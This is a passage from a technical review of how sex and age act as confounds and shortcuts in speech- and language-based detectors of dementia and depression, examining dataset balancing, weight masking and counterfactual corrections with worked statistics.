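A second rule has the same accuracy. If the model can recognise women from their other words, it could flag only the women who don't mention a husband. It would correctly classify 60 healthy women, 70 ill women and all 100 healthy men, again 230 of 400. But it would wrongly flag 40% of the healthy women and none of the healthy men, and it would miss every ill man. Accuracy alone can't show which rule a model has learned or which sex it wrongly flags more often.

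Balancing fails here because it makes illness equally common among women and men overall, but not among women who mention a husband and women who don't. Half of all the women are ill, but the rate is 33% among those who mention a husband and 64% among those who don't. Among people who don't mention one, sex is informative again, since 64% of the women and 50% of the men are ill. In general, balancing by sex removes the association between sex and the diagnosis across the whole dataset, but not the association between a word and the diagnosis among people of the same sex.

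The table doesn't show why healthy women mention husbands more. The word "husband" could be a proxy for marital status, partly a marker of disease, or an artefact of recruiting healthy volunteers from among patients' wives. Matching by sex and age leaves all three possibilities open, because people of the same sex and age can still differ in marital status, education, and whether they joined a study through a clinic or an advertisement.

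### Variables nobody recorded

Schrouff and colleagues work out when joint balancing is sufficient. Applied to sex and disease, their first condition is roughly that the features sex influences give no further information about illness once a person's sex is known. The second is roughly that the markers look the same in ill women as in ill men. The word "husband" violates the first condition, and swearing violates the second if depression increases it only in men.

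They changed the digit images to test what happens when the conditions fail. In one version, they added a green cross at the top left or top right, and its position was also linked to the digit. They then balanced the data by colour but not by the cross's position, as if nobody had recorded it. On images where the cross no longer predicted the digit, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group. The cross is analogous to widowhood in a study that balances only by sex.

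In another version, the colour of the noise depended on the combination of the digit and a second variable. One colour appeared only when both had a particular value, much as only women, and usually healthy ones, say "husband". Balancing the digit against the second variable left the colour as a shortcut. On test images without this link, the network's accuracy in the worst group was zero.

The same problem occurs in photographs without any planted features. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained networks to recognise objects or activities in photographs of people. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess from the first network's outputs whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

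With the original object dataset, the attacker was right 70% of the time. The team then selected photographs so that each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. The correct labels now revealed little about whether a picture showed a man or a woman (53%), but the attacker was still right 63% of the time. For activities, its accuracy fell only from 77% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used things in the photographs that nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in those pictures. A network could learn to treat children as evidence of cooking. If children appear more often with women elsewhere in the dataset, the network will overpredict cooking for women. Children play the same role here as marital status in the "husband" example.

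The team also compared the attacker's accuracy using the network's scores with its accuracy using the correct labels, after adding random errors to the labels to match the network's performance. By this measure, balancing didn't reduce the excess, which stayed at about 10 percentage points for objects. This comparison may overstate the excess, because the network's scores were graded while the labels were only yes or no, and graded scores carry more information, including about the person in the picture.

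Schrouff and colleagues found a more encouraging result when the task was to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In the original data, half of the women but only about 7% of the men were blond. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 31% to 67%, still below the overall accuracy of 84%. Follow-up tests suggested that another confounder probably caused the remaining gap, but the researchers could not identify it.

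### Balancing every word

If "husband" still predicts the diagnosis after balancing by sex, one response is to balance the word itself, so that ill and healthy people use it equally often. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) provide the theory for this approach in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, no single word should predict the label, because a word's meaning depends on context, and even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious.

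Their model of how such correlations arise fits the "husband" example well. Imagine an unbiased pool in which a word is equally common with both labels. Whoever collects the data rejects a fraction r of the examples that combine the word with one of the labels, and draws replacements. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the other label is

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

In the invented dataset, 60 of the 90 people who mention a husband are healthy. This share of 2/3 corresponds to r = 1/2, as if the researchers had turned away half of the ill women who would have mentioned a husband. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would leave the share at 2/3 and make the false pattern look more certain.

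Gardner and colleagues also offer a test for finding such words. If n examples contain the word and a share p̂ of them have a given label, then with two equally common labels

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

For "husband", n is 90 and p̂ is 2/3, so z is 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.3 for testing one word at the 1% level. But a researcher who doesn't know which word to suspect has to test the whole vocabulary. A standard correction for 1,000 words raises the threshold to about 4.3, so the test would no longer flag "husband". In a dataset the size of the ADReSS training set, with 30 ill and 30 healthy women and the same rates of use, z would be 1.7, so a test that flags no words there is weak evidence that there are no shortcuts.

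Models can pick up weak correlations too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for words with the weakest. Many of the strongly linked words were common ones, such as "for" and "to", that were only slightly unevenly distributed across the labels. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

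Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words doesn't remove all shortcuts. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will misjudge "not very good". Similarly, ill and healthy women in a clinical dataset might mention husbands equally often, but the ill women might say "my late husband" more often.

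The next step is to balance pairs of words, then longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that once every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, a model has nothing left to learn. They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise, but argue that it can't remove all of them without also removing useful information.

This objection is even stronger for diagnosis. Gardner and colleagues' premise suits a test of language understanding, but a clinical language classifier is supposed to find markers of disease, and balancing a marker would remove the evidence it provides. Researchers would have to know which words are markers before deciding which to balance, and that is usually what they are trying to find out.

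### The Pitt recordings before and after balancing

Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, tested balancing on dementia data. They took Cookie Theft recordings of 229 people from the Pitt corpus, 139 with cognitive impairment and 90 without, and removed the interviewer's speech. They converted the audio into numbers with wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. Several simple classifiers then used these numbers, without transcripts, to predict who was impaired.

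The team compared the original data with two smaller versions. For the first, they dropped 49 patients at random so that the diagnosis groups were the same size. For the second, they kept 39 people in each combination of sex and diagnosis, which balanced sex as well. The results below are for one classifier, averaged over five random splits of the speakers into training and test sets. The values of α follow from the group sizes.

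| Version | Speakers | α | Healthy women and men wrongly flagged | Ill women and men correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 229 | 1.26 | 32% and 14% | 83% and 76% |
| Equal diagnoses | 180 | 1.35 | 28% and 15% | 80% and 69% |
| Equal diagnoses and sexes | 156 | 1.00 | 27% and 14% | 74% and 74% |

Equalising the diagnoses alone slightly increased α, because it removed patients without changing their mix of women and men. Equalising sex as well closed the gap between women and men in the share of ill people the classifier detected. But the false positive gap stayed at 13 percentage points, and healthy women were still about twice as likely as healthy men to be classified as impaired. Sheng and colleagues' BERT dementia classifier also still had a sex gap after balancing.

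The results were less consistent for a second classifier, which used a different layer of wav2vec 2.0. In the original data, it wrongly flagged 22% of healthy women and 25% of healthy men. With equal diagnoses, both rates were 22%. A large gap appeared only after full balancing, when the rates were 30% for women and 18% for men.

These differences come from very few people, with 39 healthy women and 39 healthy men in the fully balanced version. Testing each of them once with the first classifier would give a 95% interval of about −5 to 31 points for its 13-point gap. Gulzar and colleagues report the gap as statistically significant, but their test compares five random divisions of the same speakers, which are not independent samples. The study is good evidence that balancing doesn't reliably remove a sex gap, but much weaker evidence about the gap's true size.

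In the fully balanced data, the classifier separated ill from healthy people less well among women (an area under the ROC curve of 0.77) than among men (0.82), so using a different cut-off for each sex would not remove the whole problem. The team suspects that an imbalance in wav2vec 2.0's training recordings makes it represent signs of impairment less well in women's speech, but they did not test this.

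Age is another candidate, because the team did not balance it. They considered this infeasible with so few younger patients, although the ADReSS organisers matched the same number of speakers from the same corpus by both sex and age band. In Gulzar and colleagues' fully balanced version, 52 of the 78 patients were 66 or older, compared with 32 of the 78 controls. A classifier that labelled everyone aged 66 or older as a patient, and everyone else as healthy, would be right for 63% of speakers. It would wrongly flag 46% of the healthy women and 36% of the healthy men, because a larger share of the healthy women were in the older group.

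An age shortcut could therefore look like a sex bias. It probably doesn't explain this gap, since the classifier wrongly flagged about 20% of healthy people in both age groups. But the calculation shows that balancing one variable can leave another almost as useful to the classifier as before.

### What balancing costs

The smallest group limits how much data downsampling can keep. The DAIC-WOZ training set has 107 speakers but only 14 depressed men, so balancing all four combinations of sex and diagnosis would leave 56 people, about half the data. Downsampling cut Wang and colleagues' object dataset from 22,826 training images to 6,156, and the networks' average precision fell from 58% to 48%.

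Weighting keeps everyone. Each person counts in proportion to

$$\frac{P(\text{diagnosis})\,P(\text{sex})}{P(\text{diagnosis},\text{sex})}$$

In the DAIC-WOZ training set, this gives each depressed woman a weight of 0.75 and each depressed man a weight of 1.30, so that 29% of each sex is depressed after weighting. But a few people can then have a large influence on the model. Schrouff and colleagues note that weighting can give more variable results than resampling and may work less well in large neural networks. Upsampling has a similar limitation because it repeats recordings of the same 14 men.

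A lower score after balancing is hard to interpret. In the Pitt study, the best average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 81% in the original data to 77% after full balancing. The classifiers may have lost a shortcut, or they may have had too few speakers to learn from as well as before. Training on 156 speakers chosen at random, with the original mix of sex and diagnosis, would help separate the two explanations.

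Each additional variable makes matches harder to find. ADReSS has six age bands, two sexes and two diagnoses, which makes 24 combinations for 108 training speakers, or an average of 4.5 people in each. Adding three levels of education would reduce that average to 1.5. Age bands are also coarse, so the patients in a band could all be 69 and the controls all 65. Tan and colleagues describe how to remove confounding by continuous variables as an open question.

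Matching can also narrow the range of people in the data. ADReSS includes nobody aged 80 or over, according to the ages listed by Niemelä and colleagues, even though dementia is especially common in that age group. A good score on ADReSS is therefore weak evidence that a model would perform well on the oldest patients.

Tan and colleagues recommend identifying likely confounders before collecting data. In a study of dementia and speech, that would mean recording each participant's marital status, education and how they were recruited. Researchers may still have too few participants to balance all of these, but they could at least check whether "husband" predicts the diagnosis among married women.

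## Sex as a confound, and attempts to remove it

Besides balancing the training data, researchers can change the trained model by finding the parts that respond to the speaker's sex and switching them off. Sheng and colleagues tried this on dementia classifiers after checking whether the classifiers performed differently for women and men.

### Dementia detection in women and men

The team took each person's last Cookie Theft description from the Pitt corpus, which gave 290 speakers, and the 394 transcripts from the Carolina collection that had the speaker's sex recorded. The link between sex and dementia runs in opposite directions in the two sets.

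| | Women's transcripts with dementia | Men's transcripts with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 126 of 183 (69%) | 66 of 107 (62%) |
| Carolina | 103 of 323 (32%) | 29 of 71 (41%) |

They fine-tuned BERT-base, a fairly small language model with 12 layers, to predict dementia. They ran five-fold cross-validation three times and calculated the AUPRC separately for women and men. Then they repeated the experiment on versions of the data balanced by discarding transcripts from the larger groups. The table shows the average difference in AUPRC between the sexes.

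| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Carolina | 0.152 | 0.102 |

All four differences were statistically significant in the team's test. Sheng and colleagues conclude that sex confounds dementia detection whatever the mix of women and men in the data, but a difference in AUPRC is weak evidence for this. Randomly ranking the original Pitt transcripts would give an AUPRC of about 0.69 for women and 0.62 for men, because a larger share of the women are ill. That difference is larger than the 0.055 the team measured.

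Balancing removes this problem, but AUPRC measured within each sex still can't detect the simplest sex shortcut. If a model adds the same amount to every woman's score because women in its training data were more often ill, the order in which it ranks the women doesn't change, so their AUPRC stays the same. The gap in the balanced data means that the model ranks one sex more accurately than the other. This could be because the disease affects men's and women's speech differently, because the patients of one sex were more severely ill, or because the model learned a shortcut such as "husband" that applies to only some women.

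### Reversing the link between sex and dementia

The team's next experiment tests more directly whether the classifiers use sex. They resampled the transcripts so that half came from women and half from people with dementia, then varied α, the rate of dementia in women divided by the rate in men. They tried training values from 0.2 to 5 and gave the test set the reciprocal, so that the sex with more dementia in training had less of it in testing. Each run used 480 transcripts for training, 120 for choosing the best version of the model and 150 for testing. With α at 0.2 in training and 5 in testing, the groups have these sizes:

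| | Ill women | Healthy women | Ill men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Test | 62 or 63 | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 | 62 or 63 |

A model that flagged every man and no woman would correctly classify 83% of the training transcripts and 17% of the test transcripts.

In both corpora, AUPRC was highest when α was 1 in training and testing, and it fell as the training value moved away from 1. Since the totals stayed the same, this is better evidence that the classifiers had learned to use sex. But repeated transcripts may explain part of the fall. The Pitt data contain only 57 healthy women, so a training set with 200 of their transcripts must include each woman three or four times on average, while a set with α at 1 needs only 120 transcripts. The more extreme training sets are therefore more repetitive, which makes it easier for a model to memorise individual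 speakers. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the duplicates weaken their findings. If copies of the same transcript ended up in both the training and test data, the scores would also be too high.

### Masking the weights that respond to sex

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Masking a weight means setting it to zero. Sheng and colleagues assume that a model stores information about sex in the weights that change most when it learns to predict sex.

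Their first method extends the Confounding Filter, which other researchers had designed for brain recordings and medical images and which masks only the final, classifying part of a network. The Extended Confounding Filter works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT to predict dementia and save a copy.
2. Continue training the model, but to predict the speaker's sex, and let only the classification layer change. Use only healthy speakers in this step, so that signs of dementia don't get mixed up with signs of sex.
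3. Record how much each weight changes after every batch of transcripts, and average the sizes of these changes.
4. In the saved dementia model, mask the 15% of weights in each matrix that changed most.
5. Repeat from step 2 with one more layer free to change each time, moving down through the 12 layers to the embeddings, which turn words into numbers.

The average in step 3, for weight i over b batches, is

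$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left|\Delta\phi_{i,j}\right|$$

where Δφ is the change in the weight, scaled relative to the other weights in its matrix.

Masking only the classification layer, as in the original method, did not remove the bias. Masking the upper layers as well did little harm to dementia detection and in some cases raised AUPRC. Masking the lower layers reduced AUPRC, and removing even a small fraction of the embedding weights changed performance drastically.

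The second method, the Dual Filter, starts with two identical copies of BERT and trains one to predict dementia and the other to predict sex. In each copy, it then selects the k% of weights that changed most across the whole network, excluding the classification layer. Some weights are selected in both copies (the overlap), and others only in the copy trained to predict sex (the difference). The team masked one or both of these sets in the dementia model, with k ranging from 0 to 60. The Dual Filter requires two rounds of training, whereas the first method retrains for each layer.

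It isn't obvious which set is better to mask. The weights in the difference set changed little when the model learned about dementia, so masking them should do little harm. But if a model has learned that men are more likely to be ill, it may store this in the overlap, the weights that matter for both tasks. The overlap could also hold real markers of dementia that differ between women and men.

### What masking achieved

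The clearest result came from the Pitt data with α at 0.2 in training, where masking 10% of the network's weights, all from the overlap, cut the false positive gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.03. AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The Carolina data showed similar trends. On a balanced test set of Pitt transcripts, both methods also reduced the difference between the model's average predicted probability of dementia for women and for men.

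Masking every weight linked to sex worked less well than masking only the overlap or only the difference. With α set to 3 in training and 1/3 in testing, the difference mask gave the best trade-off between AUPRC and the false positive gap on Pitt, and the Extended Confounding Filter gave the best on Carolina. Both methods did better than two earlier methods that add small modules to a network to suppress a sensitive attribute.

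The reduction from 0.23 to 0.03 is large but imprecise, because each test set contains only 12 or 13 healthy women, so misclassifying one more of them raises the women's false positive rate by about eight percentage points. The team also tried many masks, and choosing a favourable one after seeing the test results overstates how well a method would work on new speakers.

The mask probably removed some evidence of dementia as well as the sex shortcut, because AUPRC fell slightly. In the reversed test data, the shortcut pushes healthy men up the ranking and ill women down, so removing only the shortcut should have raised AUPRC. This fits the team's finding that the weights for the two tasks are entangled. They compared the 15% of weights that changed most for dementia with the 15% that changed most for sex, and found that the overlap varied by layer and jumped in the last one.

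Masking could also close the false positive gap by lowering all the model's probabilities. If the model then flagged hardly anyone, both false positive rates would be close to zero, and so would the gap. This would not show up in AUPRC, which does not depend on the cut-off. Ruling it out requires both rates as well as the gap. Masking the same number of randomly chosen weights would also help to check whether the choice of weights matters.

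The experiments use one small model and two small corpora. They are good evidence that masking can make a BERT classifier's outputs for women and men more similar with a modest loss in performance, but weaker evidence that the resulting classifier relies on markers of dementia.

### Closing the gap by flagging nearly everyone

In depression detection, a gap between the sexes has in fact closed for the wrong reason. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text about mental health, on the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. They then balanced the data to 19 people in each combination of sex and diagnosis and tried two changes to the training objective. The first trains the model on its errors in whichever group it currently handles worst. The second adds a penalty for unequal errors:

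$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max_{i,j}\left|L_i - L_j\right|$$

Here L measures the model's error, i and j are groups of speakers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The paper reports recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of healthy people correctly classified as healthy. The false positive rate is therefore 1 plus recall minus twice the balanced accuracy.

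| Training | Depressed women and men detected | Healthy women and men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53% and 39% | 8% and 5% |
| Worst group | 82% and 73% | 35% and 32% |
| Penalty for unequal errors | 81% and 77% | 63% and 65% |

With the penalty, the model treated women and men almost equally, but largely because it flagged most people of both sexes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.59 for women and 0.56 for men, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The worst-group version is more useful, though some of its improvement in recall may come from balancing the data.

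Some labels may also be wrong. Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed people among 186 speakers, but the counts in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* add up to 57 among 189. The differences among women and among men are both what one would expect if Junias and colleagues had left out three speakers and counted the 14 depressed people in the official test set as not depressed.

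### An early test on depressed speech

In 2020, *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* pointed out that 17 of the 44 women in the DAIC-WOZ training set were depressed, but only 14 of the 63 men. The researchers rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network that detects depression from spectrograms, which show how a voice's energy is spread across frequencies over time. When they trained it on 14 recordings from each combination of sex and diagnosis, its average F1 on the 35 validation speakers fell from 0.627 to 0.539.

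They suspected that the network had been using speakers' sex as a cue, because spectrograms emphasise pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract. The F1 of networks that took raw audio changed less, rising by up to 0.022 or falling by up to 0.031 depending on their design and settings.

A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain DepAudioNet's fall. Its standard training procedure already reduces the healthy group to the size of the depressed group, so balancing by sex as well only shrank the training set from 62 recordings to 56. The F1 for depressed women changed most, falling from 0.619 to 0.397. Seven of the 19 women in the validation set were depressed, so labelling every woman as depressed would give an F1 of 0.54. The original network could therefore have reached much of its score by readily labelling women as depressed. The experiment had too few speakers to be more than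 suggestive.

### Subtracting the effect of sex

The counterfactual method published in 2025 tries to remove the influence of sex from each prediction. It trains two models together on DAIC-WOZ recordings. One receives only the speaker's sex and gives a score, $D_s$, for each possible diagnosis. The other receives features of the voice along with the speaker's sex and gives a score $D_v$. The method combines them as

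$$\log\sigma(D_s + D_v)$$

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The idea is that the sex-only model will absorb the higher rate of depression among women, so that the voice model doesn't have to learn it.

At test time, the method also calculates what the combined model would output if it knew nothing but the speaker's sex. It does this by replacing $D_v$ with a learned constant, ε, and subtracts the result:

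$$\log\sigma(D_s + D_v) - \log\sigma(D_s + \varepsilon)$$

The second term has one value for all women and another for all men, so subtracting it can't change how the model ranks women against other women or men against other men. It has the same effect on the diagnoses as giving each sex its own cut-off, an approach that the paper criticises for leaving biased features in the model. Training the two models together could change those features, but the voice model still receives the speaker's sex as an input and could also use pitch as a further clue.

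The researchers tested the method on the official test set of 47 people. The paper's text gives the number of depressed men in that set as 7 of 25, but its table lists 23 men. The table must be right, because 7 of 23 is the stated 30.4%, and 23 men plus 24 women make 47.

They used two kinds of voice model, STA and NetVLAD. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.2% with STA and from 80.9% to 83.0% with NetVLAD. Each gain is one more person classified correctly. The share of women flagged, divided by the share of men flagged, fell from 2.64 to 0.72 with STA and from 1.92 to 0.75 with NetVLAD. The number of people each model flagged can be worked out from these figures and the F1 scores.

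| | Depressed women and men detected (7 of each) | Healthy women (of 17) and men (of 16) wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STA, before | 5 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| STA, after | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| NetVLAD, before | 6 and 4 | 4 and 1 |
| NetVLAD, after | 5 and 6 | 2 and 3 |

With STA, the method detected seven depressed people both before and after the correction, but afterwards two more of them were men and two fewer were women. The paper concludes that accuracy and recall improved for both sexes, yet both models detected fewer depressed women. Among healthy people, the models wrongly flagged women more often than men before the correction, and men more often than women afterwards.

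Cutting the training data to 19 people per group brought the ratio of women to men flagged closer to 1, at 0.96 and 0.84. It also lowered the number of people classified correctly, by one with STA and two with NetVLAD. Differences this small can't establish which method is better. The experiment does support the claim that subtracting the sex-only prediction moves diagnoses from women to men. That shift suits a test set in which the two sexes have nearly the same rate of depression, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better at detecting depression from voice.

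### Why equal accuracy does not rule out a shortcut

Some studies have found little difference between the sexes. An early one is *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, by Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018). They cut the women's data to match the men's in size and share of ill speakers. Their best neural network then classified 86.6% of the men's data and 86.2% of the women's correctly. They concluded that the network had detected no significant difference between the language of men and women with Alzheimer's disease.

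These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because labelling every utterance "ill" would already score 79.8% on the full dataset of Karlekar and colleagues, who classified single utterances, most of them from patients. They also report that nearly all the errors were on healthy speakers' utterances. If the men's data had the same mix and all the errors were of this kind, an accuracy of 86.6% would mean that the network labelled two thirds of the healthy utterances "ill".

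The network may also have used a shortcut unrelated to sex. The team included the story recall recordings, which come only from the dementia group, so a model that recognised this task could use it to predict dementia equally well in women and men.

In a more recent check, Lima and colleagues compared their dementia classifier's performance by sex and age, found "high demographic parity" and called the classifier fair. But their test set has only about 27 men and 44 women. Even if the classifier were right for 76.5% of each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −20 to 20 percentage points. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026), which had recordings from 2,058 people, emphasises gaps by age and language rather than sex.

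Junias and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with one labelled interview as an example. It detected 81% of depressed women and 74% of depressed men. When the prompt listed signs of depression and told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender, it detected 81% and 78%, which the paper counts as a reduction in bias. But by the same calculation as before, it wrongly flagged about 27% of healthy women and 38% of healthy men, compared with 23% and 36% under the simpler prompt. The longer prompt narrowed the gap in detection rates but left most of the gap in false positives.

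A model can be equally accurate for both sexes and still rely entirely on sex. In the earlier example with α at 3, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are ill, so a model that flags every woman and no man is 75% accurate for each sex without using anything they say. It wrongly flags all the healthy women and none of the healthy men.

The STA model had a milder version of this problem before the correction. It correctly classified 16 of 24 women (67%) and 16 of 23 men (70%), but it wrongly flagged 35% of the healthy women and 13% of the healthy men. Accuracy was still similar for both sexes because the model missed more cases among men, which roughly offset its extra false alarms among women.

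Comparing the sexes on false positives and missed cases separately would reveal the problem in both models. It would not reveal a shortcut that causes errors equally often for each sex, as the recall task might. An invariance test, such as swapping the gendered words in a transcript, measures reliance on sex more directly.

### Separate models for women and men

All these corrections push a model towards treating women and men alike, but the disease may affect their speech differently. Clarke, Bedetti and colleagues studied this in *Investigating sex differences in connected speech across the Alzheimer's disease spectrum* (2025) by training separate models for women and men on Cookie Theft descriptions from 751 people. A model trained only on women can't learn that women are more often ill than men. Separate training removes only that kind of shortcut, because the model can still use "husband"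 as a sign that a woman is married.

The team measured 40 features of vocabulary, meaning and grammar and adjusted them for age and education. They then trained ten simple classifiers, one per sex for each of five conditions, ranging from self-reported memory problems to Alzheimer's disease. Each classifier's task was to separate people with the condition from unimpaired people of the same sex.

The classifiers did better for women in three of the five conditions, but only the difference for mild cognitive impairment remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.02). For that condition and for self-reported problems, the women's classifiers did better than chance and the men's did worse.

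The classifiers for men and for women both beat chance at detecting Alzheimer's disease combined with vascular damage, so Clarke and colleagues compared the most important features in each. Men and women with this condition both used complex sentences. The men spoke fluently but gave little detail, and they used more words that suggest trouble finding a word, such as "remember". The women hesitated more, with fillers such as "um", repeated themselves and relied on common words.

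These differences are plausible but not yet established. Dividing 751 people by sex and six diagnostic groups leaves an average of 63 in each combination, and two classifiers trained on different small samples will rank features somewhat differently even if the disease affects everyone the same way. A stronger analysis would test whether each feature's link with the disease differs significantly between women and men.

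Several studies of the voice have also found illness easier to detect in women. *Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 for a women's model and 0.52 for a men's model, but the two models together used only 60 recordings. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* compared seven kinds of classifier on Brazilian speakers' accounts of their past week. All seven did better for women, and the highest areas under the curve were 0.95 for women and 0.76 for men. However, Gulzar and colleagues found the opposite in their fully balanced Pitt data.

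A gap in performance between the sexes may partly reflect a difference in age. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) used 690 recordings of people holding the vowel "ah", half from each sex and half from people with the disease. With the best pretrained speech model, F1 was 83% for women and 54% for men, and the men's results did not beat chance with any of five methods. But the women in this dataset were on average seven years older than the men. In a smaller set of 452 recordings, where both sexes averaged just under 60, F1 was 61% for women and 52% for men. The smaller amount of training data and the change in ages may each explain some of the fall for women.

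Akhaddar and colleagues also trained models on one sex at a time. None of them beat chance, even on the sex they were trained on, perhaps partly because each had only half the data. Lack of data is also a serious obstacle to training single-sex models in depression research. The DAIC-WOZ training set, for example, includes only 14 depressed men.

If Clarke and colleagues' findings hold up, a classifier should treat hesitation as stronger evidence of dementia in a woman's description than in a man's, and missing detail as stronger evidence in a man's. To make this distinction, a single model may rely on weights that matter for both sex and dementia, which are the weights that Sheng and colleagues' overlap mask sets to zero.

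## Age as a risk factor, a cause of language change and a shortcut

Age is harder to deal with than sex. It is continuous, so researchers can't simply sort speakers into two groups and equalise them. It also strongly affects the risk of dementia. Petti and colleagues report that Alzheimer's disease affects 1 in 14 people over 65 and 1 in 6 over 80. Healthy ageing also slows speech and adds pauses, which are signs of dementia and depression too, so a long pause may reflect either disease or age.

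### Older patients and younger controls

In the dementia studies that Petti and colleagues reviewed, patients with Alzheimer's disease were "very often significantly older" than controls. The patients' mean age was 74.8 across the 14 datasets that reported it, and the controls' was 66.9 across the 18 that reported it. Petti and colleagues did not give the number of studies with an age gap. Only 64% of the studies reported their participants' sex and age.

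A rough calculation shows how much a classifier could gain from such a gap. Suppose a single study has this gap, equal numbers of patients and controls, and normally distributed ages in each group with a standard deviation of 8 years. Labelling everyone over 71 as ill would then be right for about 69% of speakers. The studies reported an average accuracy of 89%, so age alone probably doesn't explain their results, but it could explain part of them. Petti and colleagues warn that the most informative language features may be signs of old age rather than Alzheimer's disease.

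### Signs that ageing shares with depression

*Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* (Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of people over 55. Depressed speakers generally spoke more slowly and quietly, paused for longer and had altered voice quality. Healthy older people also speak more slowly and pause more often than younger people, and changes in the vocal tract, lungs and muscles make their voices hoarser and breathier. Cognitive impairment affects rhythm and voice quality too.

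The review concludes that false positives are much more common among older adults when the model's examples of healthy voices come from younger people. One study in the review trained separate classifiers for four age groups, which improved accuracy. But accuracy ranged from 66% to 79%, and 27 of the 38 people in each group were depressed, so labelling everyone as depressed would have been right 71% of the time.

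Adjusting for age may not be enough, because older people of the same age differ in their cognitive health. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* followed 89 Korean speakers with mild cognitive impairment, whose average age was 78. They read the same passage aloud each year for up to three years and took tests of depression and cognition each time. After adjustment for age and sex, the timing of their speech was significantly related to depression (p = 0.004). After further adjustment for their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, the relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.066).

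The paper takes this as evidence that timing reflects cognitive decline. But Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues note that memory problems are common in late-life depression, so depression itself may have lowered the cognitive scores. If so, adjusting for cognition would remove part of the effect of depression.

Pitch is one of the most widely used signs of depression in younger adults, but in the Korean data, the sensitivity and specificity of a classifier using only pitch features averaged 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper suggests that variation due to age masked the signal, but the study had no younger group for comparison.

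### Depression models tested on older speakers

*Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained on younger people works for older ones. The study used two collections of speech from the company Ellipsis Health. In both, people answered an app's questions on topics such as home life, then filled in the PHQ-8 questionnaire.

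The team trained a language model on automatic transcripts of 12,872 sessions from a general population with an average age of 30. They tested it on 3,078 sessions from new speakers in that population and, without retraining, on 687 sessions from 161 patients in a retirement community. The area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for the general population and 0.76 for the retirement community.

Rutowski and colleagues call this loss modest, but fewer than half of the senior group's sessions came from people over 65. The area was 0.69 for those sessions and 0.78 for sessions from people aged 46 to 65, so the loss for people over 65 was about twice the overall loss.

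Age may not be the only cause. The senior group's sessions were shorter (about 450 words instead of 800), and speech recognition may have made more errors on older voices. The model also did much better on seniors whose questionnaire scores stayed on the same side of the cut-off from week to week (0.82) than on those whose scores crossed it (0.61).

The area under the curve for one age group, like AUPRC measured within each sex, can't show whether the model raises the predicted probability of depression by the same amount for everyone in that group. A model that did this for older people would flag more healthy older people at a cut-off that suits younger speakers. The paper's sensitivities and specificities don't show this either, because they are for cut-offs that make sensitivity and specificity about equal.

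Rutowski and colleagues tested the model as a whole, so their results don't show which features transferred. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) compared individual features in two German cities. Participants described a positive and a negative event in their lives. The 96 people in Aachen had an average age of 26 and the 39 in Oldenburg about 40, so the older group was middle-aged.

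They report that measures of timing and of the sound spectrum were linked to depression in both cities. The timing result mostly reflects the length of the stories. Depressed people's negative stories lasted 81 seconds on average, compared with 31 for controls, but pauses took up about the same share of both (58% and 56%). One of the spectral measures, the first mel-frequency cepstral coefficient, transferred less well between the cities than the paper implies. In the positive stories, its average was higher for depressed people than for controls in Aachen (102 compared with 85), but slightly lower in Oldenburg (102 compared with 105).

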